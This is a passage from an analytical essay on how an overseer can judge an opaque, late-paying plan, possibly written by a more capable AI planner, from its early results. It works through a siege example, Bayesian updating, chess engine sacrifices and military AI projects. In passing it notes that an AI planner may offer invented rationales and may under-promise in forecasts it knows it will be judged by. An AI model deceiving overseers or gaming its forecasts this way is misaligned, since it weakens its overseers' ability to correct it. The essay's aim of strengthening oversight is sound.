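# How much partial execution reveals about the quality of an opaque plan

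## The overseer's problem: judging a plan it cannot read before the plan has paid off

A plan's overseer is whoever can let it continue, change it or stop it. Overseers usually have to judge a plan before it ends. A hospital board reviews a drug trial halfway through, an investor looks at a company in its second year, and a cabinet reviews a war after the first winter. They work from early results, meaning anything they can observe about the world during execution, before the final result comes in. Early results are a poor guide when the payoff comes late, especially if the overseer does not understand the plan.

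A plan pays off late when most of its value arrives at the end. A bridge that is four-fifths built carries no traffic, so its state during construction matters to the overseer mainly as a sign of what is coming. A plan is opaque when the overseer can see its steps but cannot work out the reasons for them, and so cannot tell how the plan is expected to unfold. A commander may read every order in a campaign plan, down to which brigade crosses which river on the ninth day, and still not know why that river matters or whether heavy losses there would mean that something had gone wrong.

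The problem has drawn attention lately because an AI planner more capable than its overseer might routinely write plans the overseer cannot read. Breaking Defense's *How AI Could Change The Art Of War* reported on a 2019 conference at the US Army War College, where officers and civilians were already arguing over a strategy too complex for any human to follow. A commander who rejects such a strategy may lose to an enemy who trusts his own machine, but accepting it means acting on faith.

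### What an early result can reflect

Suppose a force sets out to relieve a besieged port and loses ground in its first month. The loss may reflect the plan's quality, which is how good the final result would be on average if the force carried out the plan in full. The definition uses an average because the same plan can end well or badly, depending on weather, accidents and the enemy's responses. Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, traces this point to Clausewitz, who held that two opponents reacting to each other make the effects of any action uncertain.

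The loss may also reflect the planner's competence, which is the average quality of the planner's plans, though even a competent planner sometimes makes a bad plan. Or the situation may be harder than anyone thought. If the besiegers have twice as many guns as intelligence reported, any plan might have lost ground that month.

When a plan seems to be failing, the overseer needs to know whether the fault lies in the plan, the planner or the situation, because each calls for a different response. If a competent planner has made one bad plan, the overseer can ask it for another. If the planner is incompetent, its next plan is suspect too, and so are the plans it is running elsewhere. If the situation is to blame, a new plan or a new planner may gain nothing, and the overseer has to ask whether the aim is still worth pursuing. Ground lost in one month looks the same in all these cases. It would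 help to compare the same planner's record in other campaigns, or another planner's results in this one, but in war there is rarely a chance to attempt the same siege twice.

Plan quality also depends on how difficult the situation is. In a desperate situation, even the best available plan may end badly on average, so a low-quality plan does not prove that the planner is bad.

### Why reading the plan does not settle its quality

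Reading a plan carefully is a tolerably good way to judge it when the planner is no more capable than the reader. It is harder when the planner is more capable, because a plan better than any the reader could have written must differ somewhere from what the reader would have done. A plan with a blunder in it must also differ, and both differences can look like mistakes to the reader.

Hill and Blair (2025), in *Alien Oracles*, illustrate the overseer's problem with the Vicksburg campaign of 1863. Ulysses S. Grant proposed to march his army deep into enemy territory without a supply line and attack the city from the rear. William Tecumseh Sherman, a very able general, predicted disaster but followed orders, and the city fell. Hill and Blair generalise that the more creative an AI system's strategic judgement is, the less commanders will understand it at first sight. That is probably too strong.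 Vicksburg is famous because the odd plan worked, and the example doesn't show how many odd plans failed. Some superior solutions also become obvious once someone shows them, such as a proof that takes years to find but only an afternoon to check.

An overseer, though, cannot judge a campaign plan in an afternoon. One expert at the War College conference allowed that a program could print a proof that its solution was the best one, given correct information, but the proof would be a search tree "so big that no human can look through it". In war, the enemy's strength and intentions are also partly guesswork, so even a checked proof would not show how good the plan really is.

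Asking the planner to explain itself is not much more informative. Hill and Blair point out that an AI system can produce a plausible rationale that has little to do with how it made its choice, and that commanders may be unable to tell an accurate explanation from an invented one. They prefer to give several independently built systems the same problem, trust the answers on which the systems agree, and send disagreements to a human. This should catch errors that the systems do not share, but systems that learned from much the same texts will share some. Requiring agreement could also easily screen out a plan as unorthodox as Grant's. According to Hill and Blair, Sherman relied on his knowledge of Grant and his trust in him. He used his view of Grant's competence in place of a judgement of the plan.

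Even where the planner has no great advantage, readers disagree and overlook things. *MA-Bench* (Lafuente-Mercado, Sincero and colleagues, 2026) tested twenty language models on mission analysis, the step in which a military staff defines its problem before anyone proposes a solution. Most of the researchers work at Scale AI, which sells planning software to the Pentagon. Experts wrote ten crisis scenarios and 1,257 pass/fail requirements for the resulting briefs. When a brief lacked required content, it had omitted that content entirely in 60.2% of cases and made an incorrect or unsupported statement in only 1.6%. A reader looking for errors would therefore have found few wrong sentences.

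Four credentialed planners graded a sample of the same material, using a written list of what to look for. Their agreement was 0.42, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The overseer of a campaign plan has no such list and has to judge whether the whole plan will work.

*The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025) compares how reviewers rated research ideas from language models and from human experts, before and after researchers carried them out. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) reports that the AI ideas led 6.00 to 4.83 on expected effectiveness before execution but trailed 4.13 to 4.78 on actual effectiveness afterward, though the later difference is not statistically significant when each idea counts as one data point. The change in what reviewers paid attention to is perhaps more useful than the scores. Before execution, they often assumed that the method would work and said little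 about experimental design. Once they had results, they noticed faults such as a project that measured success differently from all competing work.

### AI in military planning at the end of 2026

The systems that American forces describe publicly do smaller jobs than planning a war. Many generate courses of action, which are alternative ways to carry out a given task, specifying forces, routes and timings. The best-known result comes from DASH 3, a 2025 US Air Force experiment in Las Vegas. According to Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, AI tools produced courses of action in under a minute, and evaluators judged 97% of those from the best tools viable and tactically valid. Human staff took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their courses of action met the same standard.

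War on the Rocks' *The Machine Staff* adds that the vendor behind the 97% figure cleaned and organised the data before running its software on the problem, and that the whole effort was a two-week sprint. "Viable" meant roughly that a course of action could work with the fuel and forces available, not that it would win. In DASH-2, the preceding experiment, algorithms produced plans about 400 times faster than human staff, but Breaking Defense (2025) reported that some of those plans would not have worked.

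Other projects have a broader scope, at least on paper. In January 2026 the Pentagon, which now calls itself the Department of War, announced Agent Network, with a remit "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". The version it launched in June is more modest. According to the department's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting*, agents scan intelligence and operational systems and give commanders options within seconds, but do not themselves select or strike targets. The U.S. Army's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT, the Army's generator of courses of action, as still an experimental testbed in July 2026.

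Thunderforge, a US military planning project, probably comes closest to the campaign plan in the overseer's problem. When Scale AI won the contract in March 2025, the project's aims included developing campaigns and allocating resources across a whole theatre for the US commands in Europe and the Indo-Pacific (Defense One, 2025). The military also wanted software to draft operations plans and play out courses of action in automated wargames (DefenseScoop, 2025). A year later, *Architecture of an AI-Based Automated Course of Action Generation System* (2026) still described doctrine-based AI support for the entire operational planning cycle as "largely unexplored" in research.

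Staffs also use AI inside wargames, and in one game an early result corrected the players' judgment of a plan. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) describes a game at the Army War College in July 2025 in which a team asked Donovan, a Scale AI product running GPT-4o, for a plan. The plan looked valid, but thirty minutes into play the team found that it ignored limits on resources. One member still defended it, arguing that the machine had approved it. Wilcox and Metcalf call their evidence anecdotal, and the model was already old by 2026. More importantly, the players could recognise the flaw as soon as they ran into it. With an opaque plan, they might have run short of resources without being able to tell whether the planner had allowed for that.

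On the public evidence, a system whose campaign plan nobody can audit remains hypothetical, and current models do not appear close to it. The best model that Lafuente-Mercado and colleagues tested got 62% of the requirements right, and the briefs from the main group of sixteen models contained only 33.4% of the judgements that a planner had to infer. Without human-written briefs for comparison, these figures do not show that the models are worse than a human staff, but they do show that the plans have gaps experts can identify.

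Auditing could lapse before then because too few people are available to do it. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report from the audit office of the US Congress, counts 378 AI uses across the department as of February. *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department's ambitions* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that the office overseeing the responsible use of AI had filled three of its ten posts that same month. A commander whose staff has no time to check a plan is, in practice, not much better off than one whose staff could never understand it.

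### Bayes' rule in odds form

An overseer who cannot judge a plan by reading it has to judge it by what happens as it is carried out. Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a result should change a belief, and it is easiest to use with odds. The odds on a claim are the probability that it is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 0.75 is odds of 3. The probability is the odds divided by one plus the odds.

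The likelihood ratio of a result is its probability under a good plan divided by its probability under a bad one. The rule is then:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

"Prior" means before the overseer sees the result and "posterior" means after.

A woman having a house built thinks there is a 50% chance that the builder's schedule is sound, so her prior odds are 1. She knows from other houses that builders with sound schedules have the foundations in by the end of March 80% of the time, and builders with unsound schedules 40% of the time. If the foundations are in by then, the likelihood ratio is 80/40 = 2, her posterior odds are 2, and the probability that the schedule is sound rises to about 67%. If they are not, the ratio is 20/60, or one third, and the probability falls to 25%.

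Missing foundations would lower her belief more than finished ones would raise it, but she also thinks they are less likely. She expects to find the foundations in with probability 0.6, so her belief after looking will average 0.6 × 0.67 + 0.4 × 0.25, or about 0.5, which is where it started. In general, nobody can expect, before looking, that evidence will shift their belief in a particular direction on average, because they should then have shifted it already.

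Only the ratio of the two rates affects how much she changes her odds. If 80% of the unsound schedules had also reached finished foundations by March, her odds would have stayed at 1. For each later result, she multiplies her odds by another ratio, calculated in light of the results she has already seen. She can estimate these ratios because she has other houses for comparison. The overseer of an opaque plan may have no good figure for either rate, which weakens the evidence it gets.

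### The port campaign

In the siege, for example, an AI system has drawn up a twelve-month campaign to relieve the port, and a command has approved it without being able to work out the reasons behind it. Each month the command reviews the ground the relief force holds and decides whether to continue.

To keep the arithmetic simple, this example has only two kinds of plan. A good plan ends at +100, with the port relieved, and a bad one ends at −100, with the port lost and the relief force badly damaged. Never starting is worth 0. Nearly all of the gain comes at the very end, because a column that stops ten kilometres away does not relieve the port.

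The overseer's prior probability that the plan is good is 0.6, which gives odds of 1.5. The overseer based this estimate on what it knew on the first day about the planner's record, the difficulty of the siege and the plan as far as its staff could follow it. The expected result is 0.6 × 100 − 0.4 × 100 = +20, so approving the campaign was reasonable, although the 40% chance of disaster made it risky.

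Ground held is easy to count, but easily counted measures can mislead. Gallitelli recalls that in Vietnam, where territory meant little, American commanders measured progress by enemy dead; units inflated the numbers, and in a later study only 2% of commanders thought the count was an effective measure. In the port campaign, ground held has at least some bearing on success, because the ground lies between the force and its goal.

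The overseer's odds that the plan is good must rise from 1.5 to 9 for it to be 90% sure, which takes results with a combined likelihood ratio of 6. A ratio of only two thirds would lower its confidence to 50%. The overseer can't judge whether a month of lost ground is enough to do that without knowing how often good plans lose ground in their first month.

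## What one early result says about an opaque plan

Suppose the command's staff estimate that rate from the records of comparable sieges, and conclude that good plans lose ground in their first month 40% of the time and bad plans 60% of the time. If the relief force then loses ground in its first month, the likelihood ratio is 0.4/0.6, or two thirds, and the probability that the plan is good falls from 60% to 50%. If the force holds its ground, the ratio is 0.6/0.4 and the probability rises to 69%.

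A command that knows both rates can therefore learn a good deal from a single month. This month has lowered the campaign's expected result from +20 to zero, which is no better than staying at home.

The 40% figure applies to direct plans, which head straight for the port. A good plan can also be a yielding plan, in which the planner gives up the coast road in the first month to draw the besiegers away from their guns and into country where the relief force can cut them off. If good yielding plans lose ground in the first month 70% of the time, and bad plans lose it 60% of the time, the likelihood ratio of a loss is 0.7/0.6. Losing the same road then raises the probability that the plan is good from 60% to 64%.

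### Early losses under sound plans

Some plans work by accepting an early loss, though this may sound like an excuse for the planner. Chess has many examples, which are easy to examine because anyone can count the pieces and every game has a definite result. Players usually value a rook at five pawns and a bishop at three, so a player who gives up a rook for a bishop has fallen behind on the most obvious early measure.

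In 2025, the chess engine Stockfish played another engine, Leela, in the final of a long-running engine championship. On move 14, Stockfish moved a pawn one square and exposed a rook. In *Whole-board play!*, the grandmaster Matthew Sadler (2025) writes that the move "initially looks like the blunder of a weak player". Leela took the rook with a bishop, and Stockfish took the bishop. Stockfish then rated its position at +1.54 (positive numbers favour Stockfish), which Sadler regards as already decisive. The rating dropped to +0.67 on move 19, recovered to +2.23 on move 24 and reached +3.40 on move 26. Leela had to give the material back by move 30, and Stockfish won the ending easily.

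For about fourteen moves, anyone judging the game by piece count would have thought Stockfish was behind. Stockfish's own ratings were a better guide, but they fell by more than half within three moves of the sacrifice, even though the plan was working. An overseer who could see the planner's confidence directly could still have become alarmed at move 19.

The reasons for such a sacrifice can be very hard to find afterwards. In *The smallest details*, Sadler (2025) discusses a position in which Stockfish had given up a rook for a lesser piece and rated its own side at +2.35. He could see that the enemy king would stay exposed, but that was not much compensation. When he analysed the position, he found that about two points of the rating depended on which square one enemy pawn occupied. A staff officer trying to work out why a plan gave up a road might have to find a similarly small detail.

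Strong judges also disagree about the same loss of material. In a game that Sadler (2021) analysed in *When a piece less doesn't matter!*, Stockfish was a piece down for one pawn and had no immediate threats. It rated its position at +3.33, while its opponent, Leela, put Stockfish's advantage at only 0.43. Sadler's first impression was closer to Leela's evaluation, but Stockfish went on to win the game.

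A grandmaster chose these games for their beautiful sacrifices, all of which worked. They show that sound plans sometimes lose material early, so the probability of an early loss under a good plan is well above zero. We can't use them to estimate that probability, or how often weaker players lose a rook for a bishop by accident, which is the other half of the likelihood ratio. DeepMind's *AlphaZero shedding new light on chess shogi and Go* describes early sacrifice for long-term gain as a habit of AlphaZero, the company's self-taught game engine, which is closer to a rate but still not a number. War also differs from chess because a commander who gives up a road loses the people who were holding it, and cannot replay the position to see whether he needed to.

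### What opacity does to the likelihood ratio

Unlike a command that understands its plan, the overseer of an opaque plan doesn't know whether the plan is direct or yielding, so it can't use the matching rate. Suppose it thinks a good plan is equally likely to be either. The probability of a first-month loss under a good plan is the average of 40% and 70%, which is 55%. The likelihood ratio is 0.55/0.6, about 0.92, so the loss lowers the probability that the plan is good from 60% to only 58%. If the force had held its ground, the probability would have risen to 63%.

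| What the command knows about a good plan | Probability it is good if ground is lost | Probability it is good if ground is held |
|---|---|---|
| It is direct | 50% | 69% |
| It is yielding | 64% | 53% |
| It could equally be either | 58% | 63% |

If the command knows that a good plan would be direct, its confidence in the plan differs by nineteen percentage points between a good month and a bad one. Without that knowledge the difference is five points, even though the force, the enemy and the ground are the same. Because the plan is opaque, the command doesn't know how likely each result would be under a good plan or a bad one, so it averages over the possibilities. This pulls the likelihood ratio towards 1, and at a ratio of 1 a result wouldn't change the command's confidence.

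An early loss is weak evidence about an opaque plan because it counts against a direct plan and in favour of a yielding one, so the two effects partly cancel. Some early results are not ambiguous in this way. If a third of the relief force surrendered in the first week, it is hard to think of any good plan, however subtle, that would make this more likely than a bad one would. The likelihood ratio of good to bad plans would then stay well below 1 after averaging over the kinds of good plan, and the overseer could act on the result without understanding the plan. An overseer does best to look for results like this, which clearly count for or against the plan even if it is uncertain by how much.

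If the early result is that ground was held, the overseer is unsure even whether it counts for or against the plan. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) illustrates this problem with a university president deciding on a promotion in an unfamiliar field. The candidate's department has told her that a certain journal publishes only exceptional work. Three papers there would impress her and five would impress her more, but two thousand would make her doubt what she had heard about the journal. She is learning about the candidate and the journal at once, so more papers first raise her opinion of the candidate and eventually lower her trust in publication there as a sign of quality.

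### Why eleven more months may not help

Waiting for more results helps when an early result is weak evidence because of chance, since lucky and unlucky months cancel out. It helps much less when the evidence is weak because of path uncertainty, meaning that the overseer doesn't know what the early results of a good plan should look like.

To see the difference, replace "lost ground" and "held ground" with the distance gained or lost each month, in units of ten kilometres. On average, a good plan does better than a bad one by D each month. Weather and accidents push each month's result up or down by a typical amount s, independently of other months. This particular plan also runs above or below what the overseer would expect from a plan of its quality, because it is more direct or more yielding than most. That offset is the same every month, and the overseer does not know it. Its typical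 size, t, measures the path uncertainty. (Both s and t are standard deviations.)

After n months the overseer takes the average monthly result. The gap between good and bad plans in that average is still D. The variance due to chance has shrunk from s² to s²/n. The variance due to the offset is still t², because averaging twelve copies of the same error leaves the error as it was. The separation between good and bad plans is the gap divided by the standard deviation, and its square is:

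separation² = D² / (t² + s²/n)

As the months go by, s²/n shrinks towards zero and the squared separation rises towards its upper limit, D²/t².

Separation is easier to interpret as an AUROC, the chance that a predictor ranks a random success above a random failure. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. In this model, the AUROC is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below the separation divided by √2. In the table, D = 1 and s = 1, and only the path uncertainty varies. The last column shows the overseer's belief, which starts at the usual 60%, after a year of results that average exactly what a bad plan is expected to produce.

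| Path uncertainty t | AUROC after 1 month | After 12 months | With unlimited months | Belief that the plan is good after a typical bad year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.74 | 0.89 | 0.92 | 25% |
| 2 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.64 | 57% |

With t = 2, eleven more months of results raise the AUROC from 0.62 to 0.64, and no number of further months would raise it above 0.64. One month of results from a plan whose path the command knew would give a higher AUROC, 0.76. A full year of results typical of a bad plan lowers the command's confidence by three points.

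By the end of that year the command knows fairly precisely how much ground this plan loses in a month, but not whether a good plan would lose that much. Acemoglu and colleagues prove a general version of this. In their model, observers see an endless series of signals but are unsure how often each state of the world produces each signal. They learn the exact frequency of each signal but may never learn the state. Two observers who start with different views can keep disagreeing forever because they interpret the same frequencies differently. Two officers who receive the same monthly reports could likewise keep disagreeing about the plan.

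They also show that even a vanishingly small uncertainty about the signals can leave a large disagreement. This stronger result requires observers to assign a fairly high probability to extreme possibilities, and it fails for the normal distributions that the port model uses. In the port model, a small t does little harm. With t = 0.1, the squared separation could rise as high as 100, and the overseer could get almost everything it wanted by waiting. The problem arises when the overseer's ignorance of the path is large compared with the difference that quality makes, which may well happen when the planner is more capable than the overseer.

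Statisticians found the same limit when combining the judgments of experts who share their mistakes. *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources* (Clemen and Winkler, 1985) showed that a set of dependent sources is worth only as much as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the value of adding another can fall very quickly. The port's twelve months are an extreme case, because with t = 2 they carry only as much information as a quarter of one month would if the path were known.

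The ceiling on what the overseer can learn from more months of the same measure depends on the offset staying constant, and in a real campaign it would change. A yielding plan that relieves the port must eventually win back the ground it gave up, so its early results would fall below expectation and its later ones would rise above it, and the errors would partly cancel. The model also assumes that quality affects every month equally, that the overseer knows D, s and t, and that it watches only ground. A second measure with a different offset, such as the besiegers' stocks of shells, could add much more information than further months of the first.

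### "It is meant to look bad"

An obvious objection to the idea of yielding plans is that nothing would ever count against the plan. If a loss can be part of a good plan, then whoever defends the planner can excuse any loss by saying that the plan is meant to look bad at this stage, and will still say that the plan is working when the force gains ground.

A defender who counts an early loss as evidence for a plan, on the grounds that good plans give up ground at first, has to count an early gain as evidence against it. Under any hypothesis, the probabilities of the possible outcomes must add up to 100%, so a hypothesis that makes losses more likely makes gains less likely. Suppose a plan has a 60% chance of being good, and that good plans lose ground in 70% of first months and bad plans in 60%. A first month without losses then has a probability of 30% if the plan is good and 40% if it is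 bad, so seeing one lowers the chance that the plan is good from 60% to 53%.

He could instead say that a good plan might do anything, and assign a loss the same 60% probability under a good plan as under a bad one. The likelihood ratio is then 1 whatever happens, so his probability that the plan is good stays at 60%.

He may not need to gain anything, though. At 60% the campaign is still worth continuing, so a defence that leaves the command's belief unchanged also keeps the campaign going. But accepting that defence makes ground held worthless as evidence in good months too. The command then has the same case for continuing in the ninth month as it had for starting, and its monthly reviews of the map are a formality. A command might reasonably accept that, but it should have done so on the first day, when it could have asked for some other measure to review.

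More often the defender picks his hypothesis after seeing the result. The command began by thinking that a good plan was as likely to be direct as yielding, and after a loss it put the chance that the plan was good at 58%. If someone then insists that the plan was a yielding one, and the command recalculates with the yielding rate, it gets 64%. No evidence supports the extra six points. The loss does make it likelier that the plan, if good, is a yielding one, but the 58% already accounts for that.

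A run of losses shows more clearly why the excuse is weak. Suppose that good yielding plans lose ground in 70% of months indefinitely, direct plans in 40% and bad plans in 60%, and that the months are independent given the kind of plan. The command's belief that the plan is good then rises to 66% after six straight losses and 83% after twelve, even though the port has presumably fallen by then. The arithmetic is correct, but the assumption that good yielding plans keep losing ground at that rate is absurd, because a force can't relieve a port by retreating from it for a year.

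So a yielding plan must include a time when the yielding stops. Suppose good yielding plans lose ground in 70% of their first three months and in 30% of the months after that. Losses in all of the first three months lower the overseer's confidence in the command only slightly, to 59%. Three more in a row lower it to 18%. Because the overseer knew when the yielding was due to stop, it could tell that the later losses fitted a sound plan much less well than the early ones.

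### What a forecast adds

The planner is the obvious one to supply the date. It can do so in a committed forecast, which is a prediction of intermediate results that the planner records before execution begins. The overseer can then check whether the force has lost more than the planner predicted, without having to judge whether losing the coast road is normal for a good plan.

In the port model, the command would subtract the forecast from each month's result and average the remainders, which removes the part of the offset that the planner foresaw. Suppose the forecast cuts the path uncertainty from 2 to 0.5. The AUROC after twelve months then rises from 0.64 to 0.89, and a year of results typical of a bad plan lowers the command's confidence in the plan from 60% to 25%, compared with 57% without the forecast. Twelve months of results are now as informative as three months would be if the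 command knew the plan's path. The command still can't explain the plan and has learned only what the planner expected to happen.

The improvement depends on several assumptions. The most important is that the planner sincerely records what it expects, and a planner that knows the command will judge it by the forecast has a reason to promise less. The planner must also know its own path well enough to leave an error of only 0.5, which is hard in a war where the enemy is planning too. The improvement also depends on quality still making the same difference D after the command has subtracted the forecast. This holds if a bad plan is bad because the world does not behave as the planner thought, since the results then fall short of the prediction. It fails if a planner writes a bad plan and correctly foresees how its early months will go. For example, an army could capture every village on schedule,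 matching the forecast perfectly, and then run out of fuel twenty kilometres from the port because the plan was bad.

A precise forecast is more useful than a vague one. "Expect some losses" fits almost any first month. Suppose instead the planner predicts that in the first month the force will lose the coast road, keep the river crossing and draw two enemy brigades south. If all three happen together 60% of the time under a good plan and 15% of the time under a bad one, a correct prediction has a likelihood ratio of 4. It raises the command's belief that the plan is good from 60% to 86%, even though the force has lost a road. If the prediction fails, the ratio is 0.4/0.85 and the belief drops to 41%. The prediction excludes most of what could have happened, which makes the plan easier to reject and is why a correct prediction raises the command's belief so much.

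An overseer can also reduce path uncertainty by studying how the planner has worked before, and chess again provides some evidence. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, searched AlphaZero's internal workings for ideas that seemed to be missing from human games, kept those that another AI system could learn, and found positions to illustrate them. In one position, most players would keep attacking on one side of the board, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other. After studying such examples, four top grandmasters found AlphaZero's moves more often than before, and their comments suggested that they understood its plans.

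That result is encouraging because it means a stronger planner is opaque partly just because it is unfamiliar. But the pupils were among the best players in the world, and the researchers chose ideas that looked teachable. AlphaZero could also supply as many examples as anyone wanted. To learn what a planner's good plans look like partway through, a military command would need records of that planner's completed campaigns, covering both the early months and the endings, and it would be lucky to have three. Simulated campaigns could supply more examples, to the extent that the simulation resembles the war.

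### From the plan to the planner

If the command lowers its opinion of the plan, it still has to decide how much to lower its opinion of the planner. The port example has only good and bad plans, so the planner's competence is the share of its plans that are good, which the command initially estimates at 60%. Any one plan differs from the planner's average because of luck specific to that plan, such as a false intelligence report or a chance good idea.

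The standard model for this inference comes from labour economics. Holmström (1999), in *Managerial Incentive Problems*, describes an employee whose ability becomes clear only gradually, through performance. *Corrigendum to “Managerial Incentive Problems”* (2018) writes out the updating rule, in which the new estimate is an average of the old estimate and the latest observation, each weighted by its precision (one divided by its variance). Applied to a planner, the rule is:

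new estimate = old estimate + w × (plan quality − old estimate)

Here w is the variance of competence divided by the combined variance of competence and luck. If competence varies as much between planners as luck varies between one planner's plans, w is one half. Learning the plan's exact quality then moves the estimate of the planner's competence only half as far as it moves the estimate of the plan's quality.

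In the port campaign, if the command learned for certain that the plan was bad, its confidence in the plan would fall from 60% to zero, and its confidence in the planner from 60% to 30%. A first-month loss is much weaker evidence. If the command knows that a good plan would be direct, the loss lowers its confidence in the plan to 50% and in the planner to 55%. If it doesn't know whether a good plan would be direct or yielding, its confidence falls only to 58% in the plan and 59% in the planner, and that one-point drop is little reason to dismiss the planner.

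An even split is a strong assumption, and for a planner with a track record it probably makes w too large. If the 60% rests on ten earlier plans, six of them good, a bad eleventh plan lowers it to six out of eleven, about 55%. But an overseer with little idea how competent a new planner is should give heavy weight to its first plan. Several plans are also better evidence than one. With an even split, the estimate would move four fifths of the way to the average quality of four plans.

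*Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues, 2026) gives some evidence on the split for AI agents. It reports 18,240 runs of coding agents on four scientific tasks, such as estimating the distance of galaxies from images. The runs differed in what the agent was told, how much time it had, which model it used, whether it reasoned in writing and how firmly it was asked to check its work. Among genuine attempts, about 54% of the variance in scores was between repeated runs of the same configuration. By the rule above, a single score should move the estimate of a configuration's average a little less than halfway towards that score.

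The figure closely matches the even split, but this may be a coincidence. It would change with a wider or narrower range of configurations, and the tasks took at most twenty minutes. A configuration also includes the information that the researchers gave the agent, which affected its scores more than the size of the model did. A command might therefore credit the planner with competence that partly belongs to the staff who briefed it. Still, large differences between repeated runs are common. Across 60,000 agent runs, *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) found gaps of up to 24.9 percentage points between an optimistic score, which counts a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeds, and a pessimistic one, which requires all of them to succeed.

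The difficulty of the siege complicates the inference further. Suppose the campaign is over and the port has fallen. Beforehand, the command thought it 75% likely that the planner was competent and, independently, 30% likely that the siege was hard. A competent planner loses the port in 20% of ordinary sieges and 80% of hard ones, and an incompetent planner in 70% and 90%. Across both kinds of siege, a competent planner loses 38% of the time and an incompetent one 76%. Defeat is therefore half as likely under a competent planner, so the probability that the planner is competent falls from 75% to 60%.

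Then a captured document shows that the besiegers had twice as many guns as anyone had reported, so the siege was hard. Nearly everyone loses a hard siege, so the ratio is 0.8/0.9, and the probability that the planner is competent goes back up to 73%. Statisticians call this explaining away. The defeat had two possible causes, and learning that one was present makes the other less likely. If the document had shown an ordinary siege, the probability would have dropped to 46%. An easy siege explains away a victory in the same way.

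The document matters because it is evidence separate from the defeat. The defeat had already raised the probability of a hard siege from 30% to 52%, and the 60% figure takes that into account. A planner that says "we lost, so it must have been a hard siege" is asking the command to count the same defeat twice. With AI agents, researchers can separate difficulty from luck by repeating each task. In *Stochasticity in Agentic Evaluations* (Mustahsan, Lim and colleagues, 2025), most agents attempted every question 64 times. The command has only one siege, so it needs a count of the besiegers' guns from someone other than the planner.

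## How fast evidence builds up when the payoff comes late

In the port model, quality makes the same difference in every month of the campaign, but few plans that pay off late work like that. A well-planned subscription business and a badly planned one both have almost no revenue in their first month, so comparing their revenue then shows very little. By the third year the gap may be wide. How much an overseer has learned halfway through depends on how quickly the gap grows relative to the noise.

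### The information share

Suppose a plan's results arrive continuously. A fraction u of the way through the plan, they arrive at an average rate of q × u^k, where q is the plan's quality and k sets how late the payoff comes. With k = 0 the rate is steady, like rent from a flat. With k = 1 it grows linearly, like the revenue of a business that gains the same number of subscribers each month. With k = 2 or 3, most of the results come near the end. Chance adds noise of the same size throughout. The overseer knows k, so it only has to learn q.

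Each short stretch of results gives the overseer an estimate of q, which it gets by dividing the result by what a plan of quality 1 would have produced on average. Early in the plan it is dividing by a small number, which magnifies the noise. The variance of the estimate is proportional to 1/u^(2k), so its precision is proportional to u^(2k), and the precisions of independent estimates add up. Let s be the fraction of the plan carried out so far (it no longer stands for monthly noise). Adding up u^(2k) from the start to s gives s^(2k+1)/(2k+1), and the total for the whole plan is 1/(2k+1). Dividing one by the other gives the information share, the fraction of all the evidence about plan quality that has arrived by that point:

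information share = s^(2k+1)

Adding up u^k instead gives the share of the payoff received, s^(k+1). Evidence lags payoff because precision depends on the square of the payoff rate. When results arrive at a tenth of their final rate, evidence arrives at a hundredth of its final rate.

The plans in the table differ only in when their evidence arrives. Each lasts twelve months and yields as much total evidence as the port campaign did when the command knew its path, enough for an AUROC of 0.99 by the end. The last column gives the month in which results typical of a good plan would raise the command's confidence from 60% to 90%.

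| k | Payoff received by halfway | Information share at halfway | AUROC at halfway | Month when a typical good plan reaches 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 0.96 | 3.6 |
| 1 | 25% | 12.5% | 0.81 | 8.0 |
| 2 | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.67 | 9.4 |
| 3 | 6.3% | 0.8% | 0.59 | 10.1 |

With k = 2, a review after six months is not much better than guessing, although an eighth of the payoff has already arrived. About three quarters of the evidence arrives in the last three months, when little of the plan is left to stop.

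A small share of the evidence can still be useful. If a whole plan would yield thirty times the evidence an overseer needs, 3.1% of that evidence is nearly enough. The formula gives only the timing of the evidence, so the overseer has to find the total amount separately.

How much the overseer learns also depends on how it combines the results. The best estimate weights each result by u^k, because early results are mostly noise. The running total weights every result equally, so an overseer who looks only at that total uses five ninths of the evidence available at any point when k = 2, and less than half when k = 3.

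For the port, k is practically infinite, so the command tracks territory instead, because a plan's quality should affect territory well before it affects the port. A useful early measure has a lower k than the payoff.

### When the noise or the path is different

The formula depends heavily on the noise being constant. The opening weeks of a campaign are often more chaotic than the rest, with units arriving late and commanders working from poor maps. If the noise is twice as large in the first half as in the second, results from the first half carry a quarter as much information as they would if the noise stayed at its second-half level. With k = 1, the information share at halfway falls from 12.5% to 3.4%.

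Noise can also grow with the results. A young company with ten thousand dollars in monthly sales may miss its expected figure by a fifth, and it may still miss by a fifth when it sells ten million. If the noise grows in proportion to the rate of results, early and late months are equally informative, and the information share is s for any k. An investor who watches percentages may therefore learn a lot from small revenues. This is probably the best reason to doubt that late payoffs always mean late evidence. It applies less well to a relief force, since storms and broken bridges are no smaller early on, when the force has accomplished little.

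Many plans also get worse before they get better. If every plan dips by the same amount, good or bad, the overseer can subtract the dip, and the share of evidence that has arrived by any given time doesn't change. If the depth of the dip depends on quality, early results become informative. Suppose k = 2 and results run at minus half of q during the first quarter of the plan, because better plans invest more at the start. By the end of that quarter, 24% of all the evidence has arrived, compared with 0.1% without the dip.

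But in this case heavier early losses are a good sign. The better plan trails the worse one in total results until almost the ninth month of twelve, so an overseer who ranked them by running totals would get the order wrong for most of the year. An overseer who isn't sure whether a deep dip means more investment or more blunders faces path uncertainty again, and loses most of this early evidence.

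### Progress and learning

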